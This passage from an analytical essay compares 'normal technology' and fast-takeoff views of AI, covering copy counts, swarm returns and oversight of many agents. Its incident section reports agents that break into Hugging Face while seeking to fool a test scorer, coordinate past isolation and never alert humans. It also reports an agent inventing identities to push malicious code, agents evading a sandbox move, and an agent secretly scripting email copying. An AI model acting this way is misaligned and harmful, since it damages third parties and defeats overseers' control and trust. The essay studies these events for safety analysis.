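Mind-like behaviour does not imply superintelligence. Dogs are mind-like, and people have lived with them for thousands of years. Mind-like behaviour also does not make prediction impossible, since the stance is a way of predicting what a system will do. But an observer has to know the system's goal, as with Deep Blue. In the score example, engineers would first have to find out whether the agent was trying to improve the system or only to raise the score.

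If AI systems are mind-like, that weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that control is fairly easy. They rely on audits before and after release, and an audit of a sepsis tool is informative because the tool doesn't behave better when it is being audited. If a language model does, a good result may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Their principle of least privilege holds up better, because an agent cannot edit a score file it has no access to, whatever its goals. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and companies will be tempted to give more to agents that have behaved well in tests.

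People can also make the opposite mistake of imagining that an AI system has a mind and expecting too much of it. An agent that plans a clever shortcut may still misread a simple instruction an hour later, and its explanation for the error may be made up. A manager who trusts it like a colleague would then accept a false report, which is the misplaced trust that Dennett feared.

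## What many copies of a moderately capable system could do

An agent that sometimes misreads simple instructions can still be very useful if a company runs many copies of it and can tell their good work from the bad. In the January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argued that people overlook the collective advantages of AI systems, which don't depend on how clever each system is. Companies can copy the systems, merge them, and distil them (train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one).

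### How many copies a company can run

A company can add another copy of its model just by loading the same file onto more chips, while a hospital that wants another radiologist has to find someone who has trained for more than a decade. If engineers correct a weakness in the model, the next update corrects it in every copy, whereas a thousand accountants would each have to learn a new rule.

The supply of chips limits the number of copies, but a company that can train a large model usually has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a token of text as to produce one. Suppose a company trains a model on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, then uses the same chips to run copies that each produce $v$ tokens a second. It can run about

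$$N = \frac{3D}{Tv}$$

copies. If $D$ is 15 trillion, $T$ is 90 days and $v$ is 50, then $N$ is about 116,000. Chips work less efficiently when they produce text than when they train a model, so the real number could be several times lower, but it would still be far larger than the research staff of any AI company.

Published forecasts also expect very large numbers of AI workers. The 2024 Situational Awareness essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* imagined tens of millions of automated researchers, more than 100,000 times the few hundred people at a leading laboratory. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues more cautiously that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the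 workforces of the leading laboratories, including agents, to reach hundreds of thousands within a few years.

These copies are cheap compared with training a person, but using them heavily is expensive. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers who used AI most heavily each used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost over $1.75 million per researcher.

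### Patel's factor of 50

Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, he reasons that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and would also work through nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so

$$10 \times \frac{168}{40} = 42$$

The factor is 50 if the person works 33.6 hours a week, which is about the yearly average for somebody who works 40-hour weeks and is away for eight weeks a year, including holidays and illness. The factor falls to 28 for a researcher who works 60 hours a week. Patel's figure is therefore reasonable as an estimate of working time.

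The factor of 42 estimates output only if an hour of the AI's work is as good as an hour of a person's. Patel was describing AI that matches the best human researchers. If half of a system's work is useless, the factor falls to 21, and someone still has to identify the useful half.

### The part of the job that stays slow

Most jobs include some work that AI cannot yet do. If AI does a share $f$ of a job $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

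$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f = 0.8$ and $s = 50$, this is $1/0.216$, or about 4.6. Using 42 instead of 50 makes almost no difference, because the remaining human work already takes over 90 percent of the time.

| Share of the job that AI does | Speedup if AI is 50 times as fast | Speedup if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

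A company in the second row would gain little from faster AI. Doubling the AI's speed to 100 times a person's raises the overall speedup only from 4.6 to 4.8, whereas having the AI do 95 percent of the job triples the speedup.

Running more copies does not remove this limit. If a person has to do a fifth of every job, each person can finish at most five times as many jobs as before, even with a million copies running. To exceed that, the company can hire more people or give the system more of the job. Giving a moderately capable system more of the job is hard, because the part that people still do is likely to include the decisions the system handles worst.

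### Errors that add up

Small errors matter more as jobs get longer. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the job, a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 98 percent reliability per step, a job of 20 steps succeeds 67 percent of the time and a job of 100 steps only 13 percent. At 99.8 percent reliability per step, the 100-step job succeeds 82 percent of the time.

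Checking the work along the way can help almost as much as using a better model. Suppose someone checks the 100-step job after every 20 steps, and the agent repeats any 20-step stage that contains an error. Each stage takes 1.5 attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 150 steps. With only a check at the end, the agent needs about 7.5 attempts at the whole job, or 750 steps. An unreliable agent can therefore complete long jobs with a reasonable amount of work, provided the checks are quick and catch the errors.

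This model is crude. Agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which raises their reliability above $p^n$. An early mistake can also mislead an agent for the rest of the task, making later errors more likely.

### Errors that copies share

A company can also give the same problem to several copies and keep the best answer. If each copy has a 30 percent chance of success and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 percent. But copies of one model share the same training, so they may fail on the same problems. The table compares three cases in which a single copy succeeds 30 percent of the time.

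| How the copies fail | One copy | Five copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| Half the problems defeat every copy, and each copy solves 60% of the others | 30% | 49% | 50% |
| All copies fail on the same problems | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the last case, the other 99 copies do not raise the chance of success. A company can try to make failures more independent by giving copies different instructions or by mixing models from different developers. A test score for a single copy does not show which row applies.

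Even if one copy does find the right answer, someone has to recognise it. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $q$, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability $a$. If the company uses the first answer that the checker accepts, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)a}$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $a = 0.1$, an answer that passes the check has an 81 percent chance of being right. Running more copies makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't include the number of copies. For a hard problem with $q = 0.01$, the chance falls to 9 percent. A checker that works well on ordinary problems therefore lets through mostly wrong answers on hard ones, where a company would most want thousands of attempts.

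Software can check a formal mathematical proof almost perfectly, so $a$ is close to zero and it is worth running many attempts. A reviewer of business plans might accept half of the bad ones. Then even with $q = 0.3$, only 46 percent of accepted plans would be good.

### What happens when agents work together

Copies can also work as a swarm, dividing a task and exchanging messages. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that swarms mostly make AI faster and do much less to help it solve harder problems. He expects even billions of copies of today's models to struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

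Naam's argument depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to a power $\lambda$, doubling the output takes $2^{1/\lambda}$ times as many agents, which is four times as many if $\lambda$ is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Naam compares experimental results with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so $\lambda = 1$. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labor makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 1.4. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that returns are logarithmic or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same fixed gain.

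One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens were the only cause of the extra experiments, $\lambda$ would be about 0.1. This is weak evidence about swarms because a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and the extra tokens may have improved each experiment without increasing the number run.

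Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, found milder diminishing returns. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that he put $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. Clark (2026) describes Ord's example in *Import AI 475*: four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel they could in theory finish in about half the time.

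OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. If Ord's range applies to a swarm that large and to the unreleased model OpenAI used, the swarm did as much as one agent running 100 to 631 times as long ($10{,}000^{0.5}$ to $10{,}000^{0.7}$), or roughly one to six years.

OpenAI's Noam Brown, who works on cooperation between agents, gave most of the credit to the model and less than 10 percent to the multi-agent approach, according to Understanding AI. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are so expensive. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit his account. The biggest gain came when the number of agents rose from one to ten. With two hours each, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more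 time.

### Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents

To find out whether teams can do things that single agents cannot, researchers have to give both the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google DeepMind study from late 2025, compared single agents with four kinds of team and gave them all the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The planning task had few parts that agents could work on separately, and the messages between them left less of the budget for reasoning.

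The models in that study are now old, and companies have since changed how they train models. Even so, James Zou of Stanford, who has worked extensively with agents, says in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that in many settings they do not work very well together. But OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management professor writes that he had wrongly expected people to have to design the organisation of agent teams carefully, much as they would build a company. He says the models instead learned to organise the work themselves.

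A newer comparison favors teams more clearly. In a September 2026 paper described by Understanding AI, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams scored higher than single agents on certain tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. The team also completed one task that no single agent did. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way, as the calculation about stages would suggest. Teams may also help because one model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so dividing a large job lets each copy concentrate on a part that fits.

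These results count against the strongest version of Naam's view, in which teams only save time, but they come from a few examples. How much they matter to the economy depends on how much work can be divided as neatly as the financial analysis was. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but it also says the question is open.

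Saving time can be as valuable as solving harder problems. A company that does in four days what would take its competitor a year can use the result first, even if its agents are no smarter.

### Hanson's economy of copied people

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) works out in detail what an economy of copied workers might be like. The workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular people's brains, and they think and behave as those people would. They can run much faster than people, but they don't have a new and greater kind of intelligence. Hanson assumes that copying is cheap, competition is strong and regulation is weak, and then applies standard economics.

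Suppose an em does work worth $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Employers gain by making more copies, which lowers the value of another hour of work until it is close to $1. These prices are illustrative, but Hanson concludes that ems would earn little more than they cost to run. Employers would copy the most productive people, so copies of a few hundred originals would make up most of the population. A busy em could copy itself for an afternoon's task and then end or retire the copy. Hanson guesses that the economy might double every month or so, and twelve doublings in a year would multiply output by 4,096.

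The most serious objection to using the book as a guide to present-day AI is that an em is a whole person. It can do an entire desk job, remember what happened last year and learn from its mistakes. Wages fall to the cost of computing only if copies can replace workers completely. If people still have to do a fifth of every job, their labor becomes the scarce part, and the pay for it may rise. Hanson also thought emulation was a likely route to human-level machines, but language models now do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

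His reasoning still applies to separate tasks. When AI can do a task without help, such as a routine translation, competition should push the price of that task towards the cost of running the model. Most companies also use the same handful of models, much like his few hundred originals, which exposes the economy to the blind spots of those models.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler returned to the question of safe superhuman machines in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that companies could develop very capable AI without building a single powerful agent. They would develop many AI services, each of which would complete a bounded task with limited time and resources. To develop a medicine, one service might propose molecules while another predicts their side effects, and people would decide which ones to test. Developing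 AI is also a collection of tasks, so services could do it too. On Drexler's account, AI could therefore improve itself quickly without any system having long-term aims of its own.

This proposal suits moderately capable systems well. A boundary between services is a natural place to put a check, and people can test a service that does one thing more thoroughly than an agent that might do anything.

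Vinge had already made the main objection in 1993, in reply to Drexler's earlier ideas. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favor the more dangerous machines. The market in late 2026 gives his view some support. One Useful Thing describes personal agents from Meta, OpenAI and others that connect to a user's emails and financial records and act without being asked. One noticed a wrong project number in an email the user had already sent. A bounded service that checked only the documents it was given could not have found that mistake.

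Competition also gives companies a reason to limit their agents, because customers leave a product that loses their money. A company can give each copy of a general model a narrow task, as the central coordinator does in some agent teams. But that limit is a setting, which the company can loosen whenever looser agents sell better. Drexler shows that people could get most of the benefits of AI from bounded systems, but not that companies will choose them.

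### The copies in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. The forecasters count these as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The forecasters also estimate how much faster algorithms improve than they would without AI.

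| Date in the scenario | Copies | Equivalent number of people at normal speed | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 4 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 | 15 million | 50 times |

The numbers of copies are plausible, since the earlier calculation gave over 100,000 for a single large group of chips. The first speedup is also more cautious than it may look. If OpenBrain had 1,000 programmers before, it has 1,500 times as much programming labor in March, yet progress is only four times as fast. That corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.19, close to the steep diminishing returns that Naam describes. In the scenario, progress is limited because experiments need chips and the copies lack good judgement about which research to pursue.

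In AI 2027, labor grows tenfold between March and September, but the speed of progress grows 12.5-fold. With diminishing returns, ten times as much of the same labor would give less than ten times the speed. Most of the difference has to come from better researchers, and each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The explosion therefore depends on the copies being more capable as well as more numerous.

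The scenario therefore depends on AI systems' judgement about research improving quickly. This judgement is hard to train because the results of a decision may take months to arrive, as the forecasters recognise. If it improved slowly, OpenBrain could stay near a fourfold speedup for years. That would still be a great change, since ten years of progress in algorithms would take two and a half, but it would leave the world with the moderately capable systems that the scenario passes through in a few months.

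### Vinge's fast-thinking dog

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs from a human mind in more than speed. He believed that people should think about the strong kind if they want to guess what the world will be like after the singularity. To show why speed isn't enough, he asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

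The dog example shows that more time cannot supply an ability that is completely missing, and neither can more copies that all fail on the same problems. But a moderately capable system can already do much of an engineer's work, unlike a dog, which can do none of it. A thousand years of an ordinary engineer's work would produce a great deal, especially if the engineer could keep notes and run experiments.

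Vinge's argument against confining AI also relies on weak superhumanity. He imagines a confined mind that thinks much faster than its jailers but is no wiser than a person, and it still escapes. So in his view, a mind could escape human control without being beyond human understanding. He did not ask whether a mind with a speed advantage closer to Patel's factor of ten could also escape.

Vinge could reasonably set weak superhumanity aside when he argued that people could not understand the new minds, because people can understand a fast mind like their own if they have enough time. But he should not have set it aside when forecasting what would happen. Although he expected machines of roughly human ability to exist after the singularity, as parts of larger minds or in jobs such as signal processing, he gave much less thought to a period in which they were the most capable machines.

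### Ten thousand tools under supervision

In the view that Narayanan and Kapoor set out for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a company's ten thousand agents are tools that its employees supervise. Bottlenecks support their view of the economy, because as long as people have to do part of each job, extra copies increase output only modestly and the human part becomes more important.

In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his and Kapoor's framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. But companies can run huge numbers of moderately capable agents without a discontinuity, so the framework still has to explain how people would supervise them.

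People could not review all of the agents' work. The Navier–Stokes run came to 880,000 hours of it, and even if a person could review each hour in one minute, the whole review would take more than seven years full-time. Checking a random sample takes less time, but it is much more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If ten out of ten thousand agents do something harmful and a reviewer checks 1 percent of the records, the chance of finding any of the ten is about 10 percent. If a thousand agents share a flaw, the reviewer is almost certain to find it, but by then all thousand may have acted on it.

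Narayanan and Kapoor also propose monitoring software and limits on access, which handle large numbers of copies better than human reviewers do. For example, a single lock on a file keeps out all ten thousand copies of an agent. Banks similarly use spending limits and automatic alerts to handle millions of payments, most of which nobody looks at.

Limits on each agent may fail to limit the group. Suppose one agent can read customer records but has no internet access, and another can send emails but cannot see the records. Each has only the access its job requires, but if they can exchange messages, together they can send the records to a stranger. A company is therefore justified in treating many agents as supervised tools only if it also controls what they can pass to one another. If it cuts those connections, it loses some of the speed it wanted from using many agents.

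## What large numbers of deployed AI agents have done so far

By the middle of 2026, companies were running enough agents to observe what happens when agents can pass things to one another. Most of the serious incidents occurred during tests with fewer safeguards than customers get, so they are good evidence of what such systems can do but much weaker evidence of how they usually behave.

### How many are running

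Chatbots reach far more people than agents do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. But a chatbot's user decides what to do with its answer, while an agent takes the next step itself.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. If that many worked around the clock, they put in about five million hours a week, the same as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. This resembles the automatic monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. These are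 Anthropic's own figures, and they don't include how many of the blocked actions would have done harm or how many harmful ones got through.

Programmers outside the company also use agents heavily. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

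### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to a test called ExploitGym. Each agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw, and other methods don't count. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked that way. OpenAI started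 tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text where other agents would find it, and asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

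The agents divided up the work. The one that had started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received jobs often passed parts of them on. The agents settled on words for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. After problems with impersonation, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They sometimes coordinated poorly, and some of their efforts broke down into conflict.

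Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. One still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run early as an experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably already near zero.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the answers. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that the scorer would inspect their records and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not actually using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hugging Face's own investigation supports this account of the motive. Fortune (2026) reports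 that Adrien Carreira, who helped write up the investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents reached private database records and private code repositories. The attack weakened on July 12, when many of them stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

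According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems only on July 19 and later paused some of its training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's conference that agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as the inability of people to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI clearly failed to constrain its agents for several days, but it might have been able to stop them if it had noticed sooner.

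### Ordinary failures and unplanned cooperation

The ordinary-technology view explains much of this, since OpenAI made the kinds of mistakes that an inquiry into a chemical plant accident might find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, reduced their safeguards, and missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected messages between agents to May. In early July, agents caused an outage in the internal system they were using to communicate. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy and restarted its experiments on July 7, and a day later agents were exchanging messages again.

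The cooperation is harder to explain this way. Nobody had asked these agents to work together, and nobody had set up the message board for them. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they cooperated so readily. The investigation did not cover their training.

Communication also makes a rare discovery much more important. Suppose each of $N$ agents has a chance $p$ of finding a way past a safeguard. If the agents are isolated, about $Np$ of them will get past it. If they share what they find, all of them will get past it with probability

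$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 1,200 isolated agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, one or two will on average. If the agents are connected and share what works, there is a 70 percent chance that all 1,200 will. Something similar happened on July 11. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose quickly to over 90 percent.

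Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that OpenAI needed to isolate its agents properly, which is still ordinary engineering. But engineers who rely on isolation have to expect agents to look for ways around it and to organise themselves if they find one, which is a reason to treat the agents as mind-like.

The agents' reasoning also supports treating them this way. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

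None of this required superintelligence. The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and several crashed their own runs while experimenting. Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. That would count against Naam's view that swarms mostly save time, but nobody ran single agents on the same problem for comparison.

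The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their numbers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

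### The British test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
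|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. That rate is a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up.

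In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had created unusually permissive conditions. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed this instruction. It also had no monitoring designed to catch this behavior during the test.

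These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same thing when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits because the agents were pursuing the goal AISI had given them, by means AISI did not want.

AISI is still unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a simulation, its behavior is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real. The maintainer would have been equally exposed either way. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier.

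### Incidents since the summer

Some incidents result largely from testers' mistakes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a simulated attack on an invented company whose name happened to match a real web domain. The models had internet access. In the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain without being told to.

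In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task, to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on October 20, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of what the two organisations published. Epoch opened a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch had recorded 487 messages and over 36,000 requests to a test address it had prepared. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

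The ordinary-technology view explains much of this behaviour, since people gave the agents an impossible task and told them to persist. But when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and found their way back to the real site. An observer would predict this from the agents' goal, and it is the same kind of evidence as an agent looking for another shortcut after engineers lock its score file.

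An agent can cause this kind of trouble without being able to replace an office worker. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November test of six models on the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

Companies have also disclosed stranger cases. On October 9, Anthropic said that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of safety training that teaches models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions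 hidden in text that a model reads.

### Agents in ordinary use

Evidence from real-world use is patchier. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can do* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly. The study found 698 incidents in which a deployed system acted against the user's intentions or concealed what it had done. That is about one incident per 260 transcripts, but people are more likely to share a conversation when something odd has happened, so the usual rate is probably much lower.

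Over five months, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while general online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing attention probably does not explain the whole increase. The total later levelled off, but the number of more severe incidents rose from 1.9 to 14.1 every 30 days. These figures are not adjusted for how many people use agents, so wider use could explain part of the rise.

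In one case, a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his personal agent whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and that it could not undo this. The gym's booking software had never checked whether users were cancelling their own reservations, a fault that had presumably been there for years.

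This is an ordinary software flaw that a dishonest customer could also have exploited. But the developer had only asked a question, and the person who lost the place had no dealings with the agent. To exploit the flaw, the agent needed only permission to act and a tendency to try things, not exceptional intelligence.

Rare faults also happen regularly when agents make enough decisions. On a platform like Anthropic's, a fault that occurred once in a million decisions would occur about a thousand times a month. A company that tested an agent on ten thousand decisions before release would have only a 1 percent chance of seeing that fault.

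Outsiders often cannot tell whether an incident came from bad configuration, weak safeguards or the model itself. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. Only 24 percent of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 percent with the exact model and version. Surveys do not supply these details either. Nearly half of the professionals Salt Security surveyed had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, Cross reports, but some of the suspicions may be wrong.

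### Companions, flattery and elections

Chatbots have probably affected more people than agents have, through ordinary conversation, including with AI companions. The flattery linked to "AI psychosis", called sycophancy, can result from how a company trains its model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too flattering, and said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

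That explanation fits the ordinary-technology view, since a company chose what to reward and people tend to reward flattery. But the mistake spread unusually fast because the model was copied. An update can change how a model talks to millions of people within days, faster than any human profession could change how its members talk to people.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Conditions this rare are hard to measure, because if the method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, most of the apparent cases of psychosis or mania would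 be false alarms.

The estimate also doesn't establish a cause, since some ChatGPT users would have developed psychosis without it. To measure the harm chatbots do, researchers would have to follow similar people who use them to different degrees. Whatever the true number is, a model doesn't need great intelligence to encourage a delusion, because it can do so just by agreeing.

The election manipulation that many experts predicted had not appeared by September 2025, according to AI as Normal Technology. That judgement predates the American midterm elections of November 2026, so it doesn't cover them. AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, so lack of persuasive ability no longer seems to be the main obstacle to manipulation, but a manipulator still has to get voters to talk to the system.

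Small effects would also be hard to detect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a campaign that shifted a close election by one point could decide the result without showing up clearly in the polls. The record up to 2025 is therefore stronger evidence against the large-scale manipulation experts had predicted than against smaller attempts.

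## Positions between the two, and the policies they support

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited ordinary mistakes, but they also organised themselves in a way nobody had planned. Evidence like this makes a position between normal technology and AI 2027 attractive, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a consistent one is easy to find. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology describes the two views as coherent worldviews that disagree about how technology changes society, and warns that mixing them risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". If they are wrong, they think they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also suggest that their own view may already be the middle ground, since they expect AI to have profound effects.

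### Whether the two views can be mixed

Narayanan and Kapoor weaken this warning elsewhere in the guide. They write that their economic argument, about slow diffusion, overlaps so little with their safety argument, about control without solved alignment, that a reader can coherently accept one and not the other. Someone who accepts only the economic argument, as Thompson does, can expect hospitals to take decades to reorganise and also expect a dangerous break-in by AI agents next month. Someone who accepts only the safety argument can expect AI to transform most jobs within a few years while people stay in control. Both positions fall between the two camps.

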